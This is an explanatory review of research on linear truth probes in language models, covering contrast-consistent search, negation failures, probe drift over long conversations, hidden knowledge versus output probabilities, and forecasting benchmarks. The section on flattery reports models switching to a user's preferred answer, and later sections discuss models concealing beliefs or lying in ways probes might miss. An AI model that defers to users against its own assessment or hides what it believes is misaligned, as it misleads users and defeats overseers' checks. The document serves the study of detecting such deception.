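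Reliable labels exist only for questions that people have already settled. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no truth labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes an activation from each. The two activations differ in two obvious ways, since one text ends in "Yes" and one text is true. To remove the effect of the word itself, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A probe then maps the two activations to probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and a program adjusts the probe to minimise

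(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the pairs. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
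| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9604 | 0.0001 | 0.9605 |

The confidence loss pushes a probe towards extreme probabilities even when the model is uncertain. If the model's credence in the "Yes" answer is 0.6, a probe that outputs 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No" has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of almost zero. So, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, CCS can at best sort statements into those the model accepts and those it rejects, and cannot measure credences. It also can't identify which group is which, because swapping them leaves the loss almost unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored CCS using the more accurate of the two labellings, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%.

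It averaged 71% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, slightly higher than the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels averaged 84%.

Neither loss term refers to truth, so a probe will get a low loss from any feature that one text in each pair has and the other lacks. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with pairs of plain sentences and their negations, the probes achieved very low losses but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04. They had mostly learned to detect the negation, even though subtracting the averages should have hidden it. A better normalisation might hide it, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge either. The probe could still detect "true and widely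 believed", as in the earlier coherence check.

### Shifting the activation to change the answer

Even a very accurate probe may use information that the model ignores. Patching shows that the activations at the end of a statement affect the model's answer, but these activations encode much more than truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested the truth direction, θ, itself. While the model processed a statement, they added αθ to its activations, where α sets the size and sign of the shift. Shifts towards truth caused the model to treat false statements as true, and shifts the other way had the opposite effect.

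This is evidence that the model uses the direction. But the test had the model label statements as true or false, so the direction might only represent which label to give. That seems less likely because Marks and Tegmark trained the probes on statements without any request for a label. The evidence would be more convincing if the same shift also changed the model's advice or plans accordingly.

### Why early probes failed on negations

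Levinstein and Herrmann next tested their probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on plain statements about other topics had classified 83% of scientific facts correctly using the last layer's activations. On the negated versions, accuracy was 41%, which is worse than chance. Adding the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 53%. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not much beyond it.

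Marks and Tegmark suggest that the feature could be close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. A model's probabilities for text follow a similar pattern. The log probability that Llama 2 70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 across plain statements about cities and at −0.63 across negated ones.

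Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two truth directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h = μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P,

where μ is the average for that type of statement. The general direction t_G separates true from false whatever the wording, while the polarity direction t_P reverses when the statement contains "not". The difference between true and false plain statements is 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements the difference is 2(t_G − t_P), and the probe's response to it is proportional to

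(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe also works on negations if t_G is longer than t_P, but gets them backwards if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, the general direction. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, including for statements in German and those joined by "and" or "or".

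The lengths of the two directions change as the model processes a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing rather than a permanent feature of how models represent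 truth.

The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, however. Levinstein and Herrmann still saw the problem in activations from the last nine of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers, where it should have disappeared. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model matters more than the probe, and Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes such as negation. Marks and Tegmark's results also point to the model. They trained probes on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested them on "x is smaller than y". In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy was 7%, so the probe labelled almost every statement the wrong way round. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the reversal was gone, but accuracy was still only 55%, little better than chance.

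Probes can also perform worse when the question contains the negation. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. A probe trained on activations from the prompt "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. When the prompt asked whether the answer was incorrect, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650.

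To repair the probe, Jang and colleagues gave the model the same question and answer under two different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. Only the instruction changed, so the difference should reflect its effect. They repeated this for many inputs, found the few directions (typically eight) along which the differences were concentrated, and removed the probe's component along them. If w is the original probe and E is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the repaired probe is (I − EEᵀ)w. Its AUROC under the negated question was 0.802, although the negated question was not used to find the directions. The method needs truth labels to fit w, but not to find the directions. Jang and colleagues negated questions, not statements, so it is unclear whether the method would also correct the errors that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

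Negated statements mislead probes in early layers. With the negated question, the uncorrected probe did almost as well as usual halfway through the network but failed in the later layers. This may be because a model works out whether something is true by the middle layers, then uses the later ones to turn the result into the reply that the instruction asks for. If so, the best layer to probe depends on what the prompt asks for.

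### Unfamiliar subjects, harder questions and flattery

Probes trained on one subject often work well on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that used only the wording of the statements. Both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations of Spanish words. The probes were right 97% of the time and the classifier 49%, so shared vocabulary can't explain the probes' accuracy.

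*Social Priors* (2026) trained a probe of Bürger and colleagues' type on statements about cities and Spanish words, together with their negations, and tested it in 15 fine-tuned models on 200 new statements. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of false statements were classified as true, the median probe classified only half of the true statements as true.

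*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes transfer between five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and judgements of right and wrong. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

Transfer is much worse when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. One of Poulis and colleagues' test statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations did contain the information, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Probes also did worse as sums became longer, and those trained on sums with two operations scored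 below 0.65 on sums with three. This may be because a small model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) in a single pass, in which case it has no belief about the answer for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not check what the models answered, and none of their models had more than 9 billion parameters.

Ying and colleagues found that probes also fail when a model switches to a user's preferred answer. They asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated the questions with the user's preferred answer and an invented biography of the user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics. Probes trained on the five types of truth could barely distinguish cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probes did better in versions of the models without chat training. In the 70B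 model, probes trained on four of the types scored 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it.

Ying and colleagues treat the switched answers as lies that the probes missed. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics, so the model may sometimes have come to believe the new answer, in which case not flagging it would be correct. Still, probes trained on these cases identified them almost perfectly, so something in the activations distinguishes them. It might indicate that the model disbelieves its answer, or only that it is deferring to someone.

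A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including the cases of deference. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some truth directions that apply very broadly, others that apply to one domain, and many in between. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these, so its performance elsewhere depends on how general the mixture is. Training on varied data therefore helps, but no one can include every situation, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

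### What happens over a conversation

All of these tests used short prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to truth directions during longer conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google.

The researchers wrote two kinds of yes-or-no question. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and simple facts about the model. Other questions covered the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). For each question, the researchers fed the model the answer "Yes" and, separately, the answer "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They subtracted the probe's score for the other answer from its score for the factual answer, then added up the differences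 over the questions to get a margin. The margin is positive if the probe scores the factual answers higher overall, and negative if it scores them lower.

The researchers first fitted a probe on generic questions with no preceding conversation, and it cleanly separated true from false answers to new questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything with the opposite of the truth. The margin between the probe's scores for true and false answers shrank after the first exchange. It turned negative after two examples of reversed answers, and the probe now gave the higher score to the answer that sound can travel through a vacuum. Without a preceding conversation, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are nearly always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either.

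To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training set, so that the probe had to find a direction that stayed reliable when the answers were reversed. They then replayed two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and another in which the model discusses chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still worked on generic questions, but in both cases its margin became negative on questions about the conversation's subject. A probe fitted only on the empty context behaved similarly. A developer who tested either probe mid-conversation with basic science questions would probably conclude that it was working, even though it was misclassifying answers about the conversation's subject.

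The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% in an empty context to zero after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues think the directions follow the role the model is playing. In a staged argument about whether language models are conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the model changed sides. They changed much less after a science-fiction story, where the model had not taken on the views expressed.

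One interpretation is that this probe never measured belief, only what the current character would assert. Another is that it correctly tracked a change in that instance's beliefs, and the mistake was to assume that "factual" would keep its meaning. We can't tell from this experiment which is right, because the model's answers changed along with the probe's readings. Either way, it seems clear that testing a probe only in an empty context gives little assurance that it will be reliable at the end of a long conversation.

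The main results are limited because they come from two rather extreme conversations, and because the correct answers to questions about machine consciousness are disputed. Lampinen and colleagues included chakras partly for this second reason. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be greater in larger models. CCS was no more robust, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

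### Controls for what a probe measures

A linear probe with more coefficients than training statements can normally separate any half of those statements from the other half, even if the halves were chosen at random. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, each with its own coefficient in a linear probe, and Poulis and colleagues trained their simplest probe on 1,116 statements. High accuracy on the training statements is therefore not evidence that the model represents truth. To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, researchers use control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They might give each city a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict it, and test the probe on new sentences about those cities. If the probe does nearly as well on this task as on truth, its accuracy on truth is weak evidence about what the model represents.

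Jang and colleagues fitted one probe to activations recorded before the model was asked to judge an answer and another to activations recorded afterwards. The AUROC was 0.741 before the question and 0.812 after it, although the answer was the same. If the assessment came entirely from the probes, the question should have made no difference. The improvement suggests that the probes partly detected an assessment that the model made when asked.

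To rule out that a probe is tracking likelihood instead of truth, researchers need to test it on statements that are false but likely or true but unlikely. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but a model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country as the last word. A probe that tracked likelihood would tend to get negated statements backwards, so a probe that classifies both plain and negated statements correctly must be using something other than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also built a set of non-factual texts that end in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. Researchers can use it to test whether a supposed truth direction merely separates probable text from improbable text.

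Common opinion is harder to rule out, because it matches the truth on the usual datasets. Negations don't help, since people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't. The right test would use popular misconceptions that the model could have learned are false. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left misleading statements out of their main datasets, so their probes' success doesn't show whether the probes track truth or common opinion.

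Some probes seem to measure something broader than truth. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between empirical facts and facts within fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. That event never happened, so a direction that covers both kinds of fact must represent something more like "correct according to the relevant source". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how such a direction could arise. It describes a very small model trained on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, because identifying the kind of text helped it predict the rest. In ordinary text, the useful distinction may often be whether a statement fits what the author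 or character would say, which would also explain why the directions in Gemma changed with the model's role.

Interventions test whether the model uses the direction, but they need controls too, since any large enough change to an activation might affect the output. Jang and colleagues shifted activations along their probe's direction, and also along random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels. The controls had almost no effect. A one-unit shift along the probe's direction moved a model that was evenly split between "Yes" and "No" to about 92% for the answer meaning "correct". When the model had to answer "B" for correct and "A" for incorrect, the same shift moved it only to about 61%. Some of the effect may therefore come from making the word "Yes" more likely rather than changing the model's judgement.

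The effect of a direction can also depend on the context. Lampinen and colleagues found one that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras in an empty context, but less likely after the chakra conversation. Ying and colleagues found small effects when they shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it answered ordinary factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, whereas the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of several specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. If so, a broad truth probe could be accurate across many subjects even though the model never uses a single signal for truth.

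## When a model's answer and a probe disagree, what does each measure?

When a truth probe and the model's own answer disagree, the probe is often right. Some researchers conclude that models know more than their outputs show. If so, scoring only the answers would underestimate how accurate a model's beliefs are. But a probe can also be right for reasons that don't involve a belief.

### Signs of hidden knowledge

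*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the answers of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model gave "yes" a high probability when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". The probe was more accurate than GPT-J's answers, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point on one question set to more than 20 on another.

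Earlier work had compared such disagreements to deception. If they were deceptive, we would expect the probe to be confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found many cases like this in only one of three question sets, where the probes also made many errors. In the other two, the probe or the model was usually uncertain, and the probes did better largely because they were better calibrated. The comparison also unfairly favoured the probes, which had been trained on labelled examples when the models had not. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the original model's probe on two of the three sets.

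Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to pick one of the answers. This raised accuracy most where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error. But a probe applied to a different task from the one it was trained on rarely did better than a measure based on the model's output probabilities.

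*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally defines hidden knowledge. A function uses the model to score several plausible answers to a question. The model's knowledge according to that function, K, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. An external function can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external function.

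One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
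| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight. Yet it gives even the highest-ranked answer a probability below 0.5. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only a perfect ranking, so the probabilities may still be very inaccurate.

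Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external function. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

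The practical gains were smaller. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external function, but the study tested only three. P(True) did better than the other two in every test, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers read the output, and a better external function might narrow it further.

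### How much recalibration recovers

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, examined where a model's correct internal assessment is lost before it outputs an answer. They took 600 short logic problems with valid conclusions and paired each conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as an added negation. The model had to answer YES or NO when asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises.

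Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the problems' 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The probe was right 89.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.964 (guessing would give 0.5).

This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge, but the output probabilities contained much of the same information. The margin,

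m = ln(p(YES) / p(NO)),

is positive whenever the model prefers YES. It was positive in every trial, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues therefore replaced the rule "answer YES if m > 0" with "answer YES if m > τ", and again chose τ without using the structure they tested on. The best τ was about 2.93, which means answering NO unless YES has at least 95% of the probability shared between the two words. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. A single number recovered 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe, with no access to activations.

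Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin close to zero and largely preserved the ranking. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's, though reasoning may produce a new assessment rather than reveal an existing one.

The larger Qwen3 models needed much less correction:

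| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on free-form answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. In both larger models, the probe's remaining advantage over the margin was only about 0.01.

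The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's ranking of the conclusions changed much less. However, a threshold couldn't fix every failure. When the models had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards with one order of the options (an AUROC of 0.03).

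With the premises removed, a probe on the 0.6B model still had an AUROC of 0.817, apparently because many invalid conclusions sounded less plausible, so part of the probe's success had nothing to do with logic. Where the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence that the activations carried information about validity. In a second task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On paths of four to six moves, neither the probe (0.58) nor the margin (0.54) did much better than guessing. On shorter paths the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so there the probe detected some information that the output probabilities didn't reflect.

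Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output probabilities already contain most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. Their conclusion is convincing for their logic task but doesn't fully account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues. K depends only on how a function ranks the answers to a question, so adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change K. A misplaced threshold therefore can't explain why the probe had a higher K than P(True). Recalling an obscure record label may also work differently from checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt.

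### Ordinary questions and common misconceptions

The kind of question also matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares P(True) with an internal measure in Qwen2-7B. The internal measure reduces the activations to a few dimensions that best separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then averages the activations in each group. It scores a new answer by how much closer its activation is to the "correct" average than to the "incorrect" one. The table gives the AUROC of both measures on four question sets.

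| | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Internal measure | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The two measures score about the same on the first three sets, which cover school science, factual claims and common sense. But P(True) did no better than guessing on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans), which has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Moving the threshold would not change P(True)'s AUROC.

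The size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate comparison, Cho and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.64 for P(True) with the same model on TruthfulQA. They also measured activations while the model read answers the researchers had supplied. On CommonsenseQA, the internal measure's AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.688 when they applied it to answers the model had chosen itself.

TruthfulQA's answers also contain clues to which ones are true. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* presents a version that pairs each correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length and format where possible.

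Cho and colleagues checked for some clues of this kind. A probe that used only the length of the answer had an AUROC of 0.54, and their probe still worked on answers with added openings such as "To be precise". But adding an opening to an answer that began with "No" did not remove the "No". Repeating the comparison on the matched pairs would show how much of the internal measure's advantage depends on wording.

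### A correct probe and a false belief

Even if a probe detects which of TruthfulQA's answers are correct, it might not measure what the model believes, because the training labels mark the model's own misconceptions as false. For example, a model might have absorbed the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, repeating the claim when asked and relying on it when giving advice. A probe trained on hundreds of misconceptions may learn to detect whatever sounds like popular wisdom, and so correctly mark the brain myth as false even though the model believes it. Treating the probe's output as the model's belief would make the model seem well informed on the subjects where it is most mistaken.

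AUROC rewards the same thing, because it compares a measure with the truth, not with the model's beliefs. If a model believed every misconception in a test and rejected every correct answer, a perfect measure of its beliefs would have an AUROC of 0. P(True) may therefore have scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA because it accurately measured false beliefs. Cho and colleagues interpret the score in much this way, since the model confidently asserts the wrong answers.

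Their other results don't settle the question. When they trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone and tested it on the three ordinary sets, its average AUROC for Qwen2-7B was 0.66. This could be because the probe had partly learned to recognise misconceptions, but truth probes often transfer badly for other reasons. They also shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% with the largest shift one way and 52% with the largest shift the other way, while shifts along random directions made almost no difference. So the model seems to use the probe's direction to some extent, but the effect is modest for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers so well.

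A better test would apply a probe trained only on simple facts to the misconceptions. If the probe classed the brain myth with the true statements, that would suggest the model believes it. If it classed the myth with the plain falsehoods, the model's answer would be a more doubtful guide to its beliefs than the probe. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to this test by training their probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, where the labels probably matched its beliefs.

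Researchers can also train a probe to match the model's answer instead of the truth. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write several lines of working on simple arithmetic questions before giving a verdict. At each token, they calculated how much more probable the model made one verdict than the other. This preference typically settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. In a task where the model was right 84% of the time, the preference just before the verdict always matched the answer the model then gave, right or wrong. Probes trained to predict the preference from activations achieved correlations of about 0.93 to 0.95.

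Depending on the training labels, a probe on the same activations can therefore predict either what is true or what the model is about to say. Neither is quite the same as what the model believes. If we used a probe of the coming answer to measure belief, we would count every lie as sincere. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their measure depends on the answer words they specify.

### Three explanations of a disagreement

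Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while a probe scores "Canberra" higher. The model might be concealing a correct belief, it might have a correct belief that its output reflects poorly, or the probe might be using information that the model never uses.

If the model is concealing what it believes, it must have an incentive to give the false answer, such as an instruction in the prompt or a reward during training. Its answer should change when researchers remove that incentive. It should also send a traveller to Canberra when asked to plan a trip to Australia's national parliament, unless the incentive covers that task too. In the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues found the same bias towards YES in the version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, which is evidence against learned concealment.

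A poor readout means that the model has assessed the answers correctly but the assessment doesn't determine what it writes. Researchers should then be able to recover "Canberra" without telling the model anything more about Australia, for example by fitting a threshold on questions about other countries, changing the answer format, or including a few worked examples. Success would not rule out concealment, since training a model to deny something could also work by shifting its threshold. To distinguish a poor readout from concealment, researchers would also need to vary the model's incentive to conceal the answer.

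If the model never uses the information, none of these changes should help. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction should not change the answer, and the model should tell people who want to visit the parliament to go to Sydney. A probe trained on simple facts should also give the same answer as the model. If shifting the activations doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it might use the same information along a different direction.

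Only this last explanation means that the model's belief is false. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a probe gets those 60 and another 20 right. If the model never uses the information behind the extra 20, its beliefs are accurate on 60 questions. If concealment or poor readout caused all 20 wrong answers, its beliefs are accurate on 80. We can't tell from the two scores alone which figure is closer to the truth.

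## What do predictions about unseen cases show about a model's beliefs?

A researcher can gather evidence about a model's beliefs by asking it to predict an outcome it can't have memorised or looked up, and later comparing the prediction with what happened. This is a different kind of evidence from a probe's score or a model's answer, neither of which shows by itself what the model believes.

Suppose we want to know how well a model understands central banks. If we ask it, its answer may only show that it has learned to sound like an expert. We can instead ask for the probability of an interest-rate cut at each of next year's meetings, then score those forecasts against what the banks decide. The model's opinion of its own expertise doesn't affect the score, and its developers can't have trained it to repeat the right answers, because nobody knew them yet.

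A long record of good forecasts is therefore strong evidence that a system has accurate information about a subject and uses it, at least when forecasting. Bad forecasts are weaker evidence of false beliefs, because a forecast is a stated belief, and the model could be concealing what it expects or expressing it badly, like the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem.

### New cases and leaked answers

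The clearest new cases are events after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Researchers can also use tasks held out of the training data, or change the conditions of a familiar task so that a memorised answer would be wrong. For example, they might ask how far a ball would travel on a planet with half the Earth's gravity.

A case can be new in date but otherwise much like past cases. Next month's unemployment rate will probably be close to this month's, so a model could forecast it quite well knowing only this month's rate and that the rate usually changes little. Predicting how an unprecedented shock would affect unemployment would test the model's beliefs much more.

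Testing a model on past events is faster than waiting for future ones, but the answers can leak to the model. Developers may have continued training it on text from after its stated cutoff. A model with a search tool may find an article written after the event, or an old page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also give answers away, because someone who writes questions from old newspapers will mostly ask "Will this minister resign?" about ministers who did resign.

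Forecasting companies test their AI systems on past events because they can rerun the same question after every change to the system, which they can't do with a human forecaster who remembers the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how companies give an AI system a snapshot of old data and see how new instructions would have changed its forecast.

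### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), avoids these leaks by asking only about events that have not yet happened. A new round of 500 yes-or-no questions begins every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data on subjects such as share prices, inflation and riots. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from platforms where people bet on or forecast events.

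Forecasters who join in different months answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those who got easier ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions on its main leaderboard, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market probability of an event is 0.8, a model's forecast is 0.9, and the event happens. The model's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, where lower is better. If the market probability had been 0.3 and the model's forecast 0.4, the adjusted score would be 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. The second forecast has a much worse raw score but improves more on the market price. For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model estimates difficulty from forecasters' results.

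The leaderboard gives both halves equal weight. It now reports a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The formula is

Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100,

where B is the adjusted score after adding back the average difficulty. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, which corresponds to an index of 50.

### Scores against the public and expert forecasters

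Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, they could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

In the year to October 2025, the median public forecast fell from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench as several models overtook it. The best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.131 for the older GPT-4.

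In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system came top and was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy or a modest advantage for either side.

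In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in a single round in 2024, whereas the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment adds that developers now know the types of dataset question and where the answers come from, so they can prepare for questions that were new to the superforecasters, even though nobody knows the outcomes in advance.

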